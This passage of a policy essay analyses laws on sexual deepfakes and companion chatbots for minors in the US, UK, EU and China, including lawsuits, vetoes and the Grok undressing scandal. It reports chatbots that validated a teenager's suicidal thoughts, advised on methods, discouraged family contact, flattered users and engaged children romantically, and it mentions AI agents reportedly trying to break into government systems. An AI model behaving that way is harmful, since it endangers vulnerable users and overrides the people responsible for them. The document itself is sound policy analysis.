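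The Senate passed a version in July 2024, but the House did not. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, shortly after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had flooded X with pictures altered to undress women and children. The House has not yet voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to Washington on 17 November to ask for a vote. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

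Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that House Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny its House sponsor, the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a success before a possible presidential campaign. Raw Story is a left-leaning outlet, and its account is second-hand and based on unnamed sources. If true, it would help explain why two bills that had equally sympathetic victims and passed the Senate equally easily fared so differently in the House, where only one had the First Lady's support.

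## Laws on companion chatbots and minors

In 2025, American legislators began to regulate conversations between minors and chatbots as well as faked images. Lawsuits by two bereaved families did much to draw their attention to the problem.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company that runs the service. The California Assembly's bill analysis *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes messages in which the bot objected to his talk of suicide but stayed in character as his lover.

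In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, the case weakened the argument that only apps sold as artificial friends need regulation.

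In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google settled a group of lawsuits in January 2026 (Axios, *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations*, 2026), including Garcia's, so no higher court reviewed that view. The Raine case appears unresolved.

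On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the same week Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

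The families sued without a new statute, relying on ordinary claims such as negligence and defective design. This fits poorly with the idea that early AI laws need both a named victim and a gap in existing law to pass. But existing law did have a smaller gap, because no rule specified what a chatbot company had to do before a child came to harm.

Federal officials began by gathering information. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and limit their chatbots' effects on children. Such orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley.

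Companies changed their products before any of the new state laws took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls in September, and Character.AI said in October that it would bar users under 18, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. Parents had reported bots that posed as adults in romances with children, encouraged eating disorders, or told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking prescribed medication.

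### New York's law and SB 243

New York passed its companion law as part of the state budget in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. It took effect on 5 November. An operator must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. It must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The law has no special rules for minors. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

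The law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could argue that the definition excludes an assistant that never asks such questions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla, defines companion chatbots more broadly. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. General assistants can qualify because the definition applies regardless of what the company designed the chatbot for. The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

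Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties are:

- **Disclosure.** The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **Self-harm.** The operator may not offer the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referrals to a crisis line.
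- **Known minors.** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement.
- **Reporting.** From July 2027 the operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses.
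- **Right to sue.** Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Children can usually avoid the rules for minors by giving a false date of birth, a weakness the rules share with COPPA. The self-harm protocol applies to everyone, but referring a user to a crisis line may achieve little by itself. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had already made such suggestions to Adam Raine many times. The yearly referral figures will also be hard to interpret, since a high number could reflect more users in distress or better detection.

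An earlier version of the bill required third-party audits. The Assembly removed that requirement, narrowed the other duties and passed the bill 59 to 1 (California Senate, *SB 243*, 2025). Governing reported that the bill lost support during the legislative process.

### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, had introduced a much more ambitious bill in February 2025. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, sponsored it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the April 2025 version, which copied the EU AI Act's approach of sorting systems by risk. A nine-member state board would have put AI products likely to be used by children into four classes. The bill would have banned the riskiest class for minors, including chatbots that could foreseeably cause a harmful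 emotional attachment.

Developers would have had to register their products, assess the risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits from July 2028. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. These provisions are more like those in frontier-model bills than like the reminders and crisis referrals in SB 243. SB 53, the frontier-model law that Newsom signed that September, requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers but does not require outside audits.

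Bauer-Kahan dropped the board, the audits and most of the covered products, partly because of the state's budget problems. The final bill's central rule barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These harms included encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in sexual conversation, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or safety. The bill passed the Senate by 31 to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8.

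A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that no general-purpose model could meet this standard. It said ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage an eating disorder that the user had not mentioned. It also asked what a chatbot should say to a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa Claus is real.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

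His reading of the text seems right. A model's answers vary, nobody can test every conversation, and a company that knows its safeguards sometimes fail can hardly call the next failure unforeseeable. The bill also applied the same standard to flattery as to encouraging suicide, which made it harder for supporters to argue that a company should keep a product away from children until it can rule out the worst harms.

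### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

In California, supporters of a proposal can bypass the legislature by collecting enough signatures to put it to the voters. After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and they merged the two in January 2026. Among other protections, the joint measure would have banned advertising targeted at children and the sale of minors' data. Critics saw it as a way to avoid stricter state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Child-safety and civil-society groups also objected to writing the rules outside the legislature, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort.

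Much of the proposal survived in SB 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Business groups also preferred legislation to a ballot measure. In April, CalChamber's coalition letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The Senate gave final approval by 39 votes to none on 31 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. It is now named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

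The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everybody. An operator that allows children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, a child's chatbot keeps no memory of conversations for later use, sends no push notifications, and stops after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

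The law also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging emotional reliance, or flattering a child excessively. This wording solves most of the problem with AB 1064, because a company whose safeguards fail can defend itself by showing that they were reasonable. It therefore does not have to exclude every minor to avoid liability.

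If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can under the statute either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. The statute is therefore looser than Lecher's account, which said operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

Audits returned in a weaker form. An independent auditor must examine each operator by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor's full report stays confidential, though the operator must publish a summary. The version before the Assembly committee in July required annual audits, gave researchers access to audit data and allowed punitive damages. Those concessions may help explain OpenAI's support.

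| | New York law | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for minors | None | Apply if the operator knows the user's age | No access to chatbots capable of listed harms | Apply unless the operator determines that the user is an adult |
| Main approach | Disclosure and crisis referral | Disclosure and crisis referral | Ban, with an exception for safe products | Risk assessment, restrictive defaults, reasonable measures |
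| Outside audits | No | No | Removed before passage | Yes |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general and harmed children | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm guide *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors. The text therefore appears to leave six months with neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits, although the self-harm protocol for all users stays in force.

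### The state bills of 2026

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Earlier counts put the number at nearly 100. The new laws include SB 1119 and a Colorado law that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

Many of the bills require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, responses to users at risk of self-harm, age assurance, parental tools, and limits on sexual content, advertising and the use of children's data. Some restrict designs that encourage emotional attachment or keep users talking. Enforcement varies more. In most bills the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, while a sizeable minority also let individuals sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). A few propose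 criminal liability, and a Tennessee bill would make certain chatbot behaviour a Class A felony.

Technology companies have tried to influence the definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, an NPR investigation (McQue, 2026), reported that Google was helping to draft state bills while pushing for loopholes, and that companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their main products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described similar bills in six states. Five of the bills had an exception for web applications that could exempt Google or Meta, and the most restrictive of the six let only the attorney general enforce the law. The similar wording suggests a common template but does not show who wrote it.

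These exceptions could matter more than the list of duties. Google and Meta offer general chatbots to very large numbers of people, and the Raine case concerned a general assistant. A law that in practice applied only to specialised companion apps would not cover many conversations of the kind that prompted it.

### Proposals in Congress

Hawley responded to the parents' testimony with the GUARD Act. A draft described in Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025) would ban AI companions for minors and require all AI companions to tell users that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies that give minors access to chatbots that produce sexually explicit content. By mid-2026 the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote, with no date set, and had a companion bill in the House, according to Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI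 safeguards for kids*.

Other senators prefer parental control to a ban. In April 2026, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use a chatbot (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). In June, the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework on safety, privacy and parental tools (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

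None of these bills was known to have become law by early December 2026. All four have sponsors from both parties, but so did the three children's bills that stalled between 2020 and 2024.

### The dispute over age checks and bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for rules. But in ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that legislators were copying failed social-media policies. Ambrose said that checking everyone's age forces adults to hand over personal information and that a ban deprives teenagers of useful tools. Ambrose also opposed time limits and warned against moral panic. ITIF instead proposed letting parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps and websites could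 detect the mark and block age-restricted content.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed SB 243 in 2025 and has since also criticised the milder federal approach. Mullin (2026) objected in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would impose a single system of parental supervision on all teenagers. This objection is strongest for teenagers who cannot safely ask a parent for help.

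Supporters of regulation emphasize the product's design. Arguing for AB 1064, Common Sense Media said that companies deliberately simulate intimacy and that children are less able to tell it from real intimacy. It reported that nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. The Assembly committee cited a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. Participants who talked to a flattering chatbot also became less willing to repair a conflict. These findings are evidence against Ambrose's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy", although the participants were adults and the study did not measure self-harm.

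Many child-safety advocates do not want a ban either. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law backed by more than 70 organisations, would treat chatbots as products, so that their makers are liable for defects much as a carmaker is for a faulty airbag. Liability of this kind does not depend on checking anyone's age. Megan Garcia has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), another model bill, which requires independent safety testing and avoids a ban. (The institute is better known for its campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.)

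The two sides are also closer on age checks than their rhetoric suggests. For apps, SB 1119 relies mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system collects when someone sets up an account. ITIF's idea is similar, but optional. Checking age is harder when the chatbot runs in a web browser. California's proposed regulations would accept an estimate from a facial scan, government identification, or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a user's own statement of age.

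A company could avoid these checks by treating everyone as a child, but adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the company knew they were adults. Large services will therefore probably check ages. The limit is also blunt for children, since it applies equally to a romance with a chatbot and to help with homework.

A complete ban on companion chatbots for minors is the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because it covers far more than the sexual material at issue in *Paxton*. If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, the ban at the center of the GUARD Act would be hard to defend, while duties to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, or to respond to a suicidal user, would be easier.

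## The United Kingdom: abuse-image tools before frontier models

The American laws on sexual images mostly punish the people who publish them or require platforms to remove them. The UK Parliament has also made it a crime to build certain AI tools, even if no one has used them to make an image.

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised both binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the ban within a year of Labour's victory, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to regulate the companies.

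### From sharing an image to making one

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media platforms and search engines to reduce the risk that their users encounter illegal content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, supervises them. The law firm JMW's note *Non-consensual intimate images* explains that the Act also made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without consent. The offence includes images that only appear to show the person, so it covers deepfakes. The basic offence does not require proof of a motive, unlike Virginia's 2019 law.

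Making a fake and keeping it was still legal. The Conservative government proposed an offence of creating one in April 2024, but its bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced her own bill and pressed the new Labour government through amendments to its Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly covered other uses of data. She wanted the offence to depend on the absence of consent, not on proof that the maker sought sexual gratification or meant to cause distress, and the final text largely follows that approach.

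Section 138 of the resulting Act, passed in June 2025, makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The offence is limited to adults because CSAM law already covered children. As in Virginia, a central part of the deepfake legislation was written for adults.

### Crimes that cover the tool

The 1994 wording on "pseudo-photographs" outlawed AI-made CSAM in Britain long before image generators existed. British law also bans some drawings of child abuse, and no court has limited it as *Ashcroft* limited American law. But it did not cover models fine-tuned to produce CSAM, as the minister explained in a Lords debate in November 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

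Offenders make such models by training an ordinary image generator further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the resulting models. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the IWF found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence for these models, and section 99 creates another for nudification tools. In both offences, a "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

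| | Section 72: CSAM generators | Section 99: nudification tools |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply |
| What the tool must be for | Creating CSAM, or helping to create it | Creating fake intimate images, as a reasonable person would see it |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 3 years |
| Main defences | The accused did not know or suspect what it was; or received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
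| In force | Not by August 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

Suppose a man downloads a general image model, trains it on photographs of a neighbour's daughter so that it will produce abuse images of her, and posts the file on a forum. Under section 72, adapting the model, keeping it and posting it are separate crimes. Anyone who knowingly downloads the file is guilty of possession. These acts are crimes even if nobody has generated an image. The forum's owner is not liable if they did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out.

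The company that released the original model is probably safe from prosecution too. The government's factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section contains no such exemption. Developers are protected because the offence covers only things made or adapted for creating CSAM, and a general image generator does not meet that requirement merely because it can be misused. A company that trained a model on abuse images without checking its data would also fall outside the offence, unless prosecutors could show that the model's purpose was to create CSAM.

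Section 99 puts more pressure on ordinary developers. Its test is what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, so a disclaimer on a nudification site is little help. The defence then asks what the company did to prevent abuse, and the company has to prove it. This is close to a design duty, though one that a developer meets only after being charged. (Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes possession as an offence for both kinds of tool, but section 99 does not mention it.)

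Enforcement may be harder. Both offences apply abroad to British nationals and organisations, and to UK residents if the conduct is also a crime where it takes place. Prosecutors would have to show that a foreign company supplied the tool in the UK, and then find a way to bring it to court.

Only some sections of the Act took effect on 29 June 2026, although the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote that the Act would take effect then. The ban on nudification tools began that day, but the ban on CSAM generators was still not in force in August. One possible reason is that charities and companies need legal permission to test such models before possessing one becomes a crime.

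### Permission to test

The obvious way to test whether an image model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to do so. If its safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image, and no existing defence clearly covered product testing. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were therefore "legally blocked" from testing or faced serious legal risk, and could not tell when their safeguards failed.

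The bill already contained a power to authorise tests for CSAM. In November 2025 the government widened it to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and text such as advice on grooming. Under section 111, ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. They can attach conditions, create penalties for breaking them, and charge fees. The campaign group CARE reported in *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) that the testers would come from the technology industry and child-protection charities. Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* quotes Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, as saying the plan could be "a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

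This resembles the testing of frontier models, in which outside experts check for a dangerous capability before the public gets access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already does this through voluntary agreements with developers. But section 111 only removes a legal obstacle. It does not require a company to test its model, give anyone else access to it, or delay a release if the model fails. Frontier testers mostly need access rather than legal protection, because asking a model for help with a cyberattack and reading the answer is not usually a crime.

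An amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, from the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron and three other peers, would have given providers of online services, including large language models, a duty to assess the risk that people would use those services to create CSAM. A provider regulated under the Online Safety Act would also have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it. The enacted section contains no such duty. The government itself made only minor drafting changes to the offence at that stage, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

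### The Grok scandal

Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. They could do this to a stranger's picture in a public thread, where everyone could see the result. The targets were mainly women, but Ofcom also cited reports of "sexualised images of children".

X first said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the blame on users, although the company's own software was making the pictures. X then limited the image feature to paying subscribers, and the prime minister's office condemned it for turning the feature into a premium service. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing.

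Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Union opened its own investigation later that month.

Ofcom could act because Grok was part of X, where users share content with each other. The same chatbot on a separate website might have been outside the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the Act covers a generative AI service if it searches the live internet or lets users share content, but not if it only draws answers from its own model. Osborne Clarke adds that the Act also covers services that generate pornography.

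Part of the government's response was already law or close to it. Early in 2026, ministers brought into force the 2025 offence of creating intimate images, more than six months after Parliament passed it. They had also announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the scandal broke. The Conservative MP Maria Miller had called for a ban in 2021 and the Children's Commissioner for England in 2025, and Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that two select committees had raised concerns. The Grok scandal therefore can't be why ministers adopted the ban, though it probably made the ban harder to oppose.

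The plan for chatbots was newer. On 16 February the government said it would bring all chatbots within the duties on illegal content, and on 2 March it proposed what became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government had no finished scheme to put into the bill, so the section lets ministers write one later by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations that both Houses must approve. The regulations can require AI services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal output and to report CSAM, and can extend Ofcom's powers to fine them. In its memorandum, the government conceded that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties, and said it did not want to wait for another suitable bill.

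Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported criticism of how wide the power was. The criticism has some force, since ministers can rewrite almost any provision of a major statute, and Parliament can accept or reject their regulations but normally cannot amend them. But ministers can use the power only to address illegal AI content and the use of AI to commit certain serious crimes, not everything a chatbot might do that is bad for a child. Those crimes include terrorism offences, so ministers could in principle use a law prompted by sexual images to address one kind of frontier-model misuse that worries people.

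The House of Lords wanted a tougher law. On 18 March it voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation by Ofcom, and Osborne Clarke's review of the finished Act says the Act only lays the groundwork for rules on chatbots. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have produced draft regulations by then.

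The Act also has a 48-hour removal rule for intimate images, which has applied since 29 June. The rule resembles the American one but also covers search engines. A service may refuse a request if it considers that the image is not intimate or that the request does not come from the person shown or their representative.

Results at X have been slower. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation, nine months after opening it.

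It is uncertain whether section 99 would have covered Grok as it worked that January. xAI could argue that it supplied a general image editor. A prosecutor could reply that the company knew what people were using the editor for, and that charging for the feature was not a reasonable step to prevent that use.

### The promised bill on frontier models

After the manifesto, the government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law in 2025 would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's testing institute more independence.

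In early 2025 ministers postponed the bill, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. By that summer they were discussing a broader bill that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work. A dispute over copyright had just delayed the Data (Use and Access) Bill for weeks, but that bill's deepfake offence was not part of the dispute and became law with the rest.

Pressure for a frontier law grew in autumn 2026, after reports that AI agents had tried to break into government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, resisted the pressure. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a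 bill for the sake of doing a bill".

This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright is also irrelevant to models trained abroad, which most people in Britain use. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion after accepting that there was no evidence it had happened in the UK.

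*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including no statutory power to get access to a model, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a better reason for delay on 6 December. He said that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it regulated them, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

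### Displacement or other causes

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that child safety took up time that a frontier bill might have used. In June 2026 Narayan was the minister for online safety, and Osborne Clarke reported that he was in Australia studying its social media ban. By October he was the minister for AI. In April Parliament had passed a second statute that lets ministers restrict children's use of social media and other online services. A consultation on the subject drew 70,000 responses, and 89 percent of parents and carers supported a legal minimum age for social media. No comparable public campaign was asking for incident reports from AI developers.

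The dates fit displacement poorly, though. Ministers put off the frontier bill about a year before the Grok scandal, when the Crime and Policing Bill had barely started. That bill belonged mainly to the Home Office, which would not have written the frontier law. The reported or stated reasons for the delay were relations with Washington, copyright and access to models, none of which has much to do with children. Ministers may have had other reasons, but the fear about AISI's access is specific, and it would exist even if Parliament had never passed a law on deepfakes.

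The laws on sexual images may have let ministers claim they were already regulating AI. Narayan had a good opportunity to use that defence in October, but in the remarks Breese reported, he relied on copyright law and a shortage of data centres.

The difference in what each law might cost Britain seems to me to be a stronger explanation than displacement.

Nobody in government argued that a single country could not ban nudification tools, although many of them come from abroad. Britain loses nothing of value when such an app leaves its market, but if a leading developer holds back its newest model, British businesses lose a useful product and AISI may lose the chance to test it. Ofcom's investigation of X shows that American ownership alone does not deter regulators, even when the owner also builds frontier models.

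In the autumn of 2026 the government still declined to legislate, although by then there were identifiable targets, including public bodies in allied countries, and a committee had published a list of the gaps in the law. This also weakens the idea that laws on frontier models come late only because nobody has yet been harmed.

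## The European Union and China: general AI rules first

China and the European Union both wrote general rules for AI companies before they dealt specifically with nudification tools or with chatbots used by children. China's regulators started with false information and political content, and the EU started with product safety. Child protection became a major part of both systems only in 2026.

### China's rules of 2023

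The deep-synthesis rules, in force since 10 January 2023, cover services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. They responded mainly to false information and fraud, including scams that fake a message from someone the victim trusts. Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) explains that the rules prohibit fake news and require providers to verify users' identities, monitor for "illegal or negative information" and run a complaints system. App stores must review such services for safety. Providers must also label output that could mislead the public, and those whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.

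One provision protects the people depicted. A company that offers a tool for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to tell the person concerned and get their consent. The rule could help the victim of a fake nude, but it applies equally to a faked speech or a comic video.

China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, moderate what their models produce and handle complaints. According to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), the measures required companies to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" but gave them no way to test whether a model did so. A technical standards group supplied the tests some months later. More detailed rules on labelling AI content followed in September 2025.

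China's 2023 measures included a vague clause on preventing children from becoming addicted to AI. Singer and Sheehan found no details about the clause and no enforcement of it, although China already limited how long minors could play video games.

In both China and the United States, the first AI rules covered harms that existing law already addressed. China had a large system for controlling online content, and generative AI threatened to produce more content than that system could check. American states had laws on revenge porn and CSAM, so they extended those. This supports the part of Kingdon's theory about ready-made proposals, but it doesn't support the idea that governments naturally regulate children's safety first.

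Existing rules also gave officials and app stores some ways to deal with sexual chatbots. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of another chat app, Zhumengdao, over suggestive content that harmed minors. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes both cases.

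### Human-like chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like chatbots on 27 December 2025. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other government bodies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 July.

They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide "ongoing emotional interaction", in the translation used by Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools fall outside the rules unless they provide such interaction. The full text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), sets these duties for providers:

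- **Minors.** They may not offer a minor a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like chatbot.
- **Minor mode.** They must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and parental controls. Parents can block particular characters and limit spending.
- **Self-harm.** If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
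- **Dependence.** They may not make emotional dependence a goal of the service, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Safety assessment.** They must assess the service and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

(Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone describe the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who seem dependent. In the translated text it applies to everyone.)

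The list of banned content still begins with threats to national security, subversion and separatism. Content harmful to minors comes fourth. The chatbot rules therefore added child protection to China's content controls without replacing their original purpose.

Like frontier-model laws, the safety assessment requires a company to examine its product before release and report to a regulator. But the duty depends on the product's purpose and audience rather than the computing power used to train the model, and the assessment covers matters such as users' ages and the handling of suicidal users. These rules would require an assessment for a small model with a popular romantic character, but not for a far more capable model used only for scientific research.

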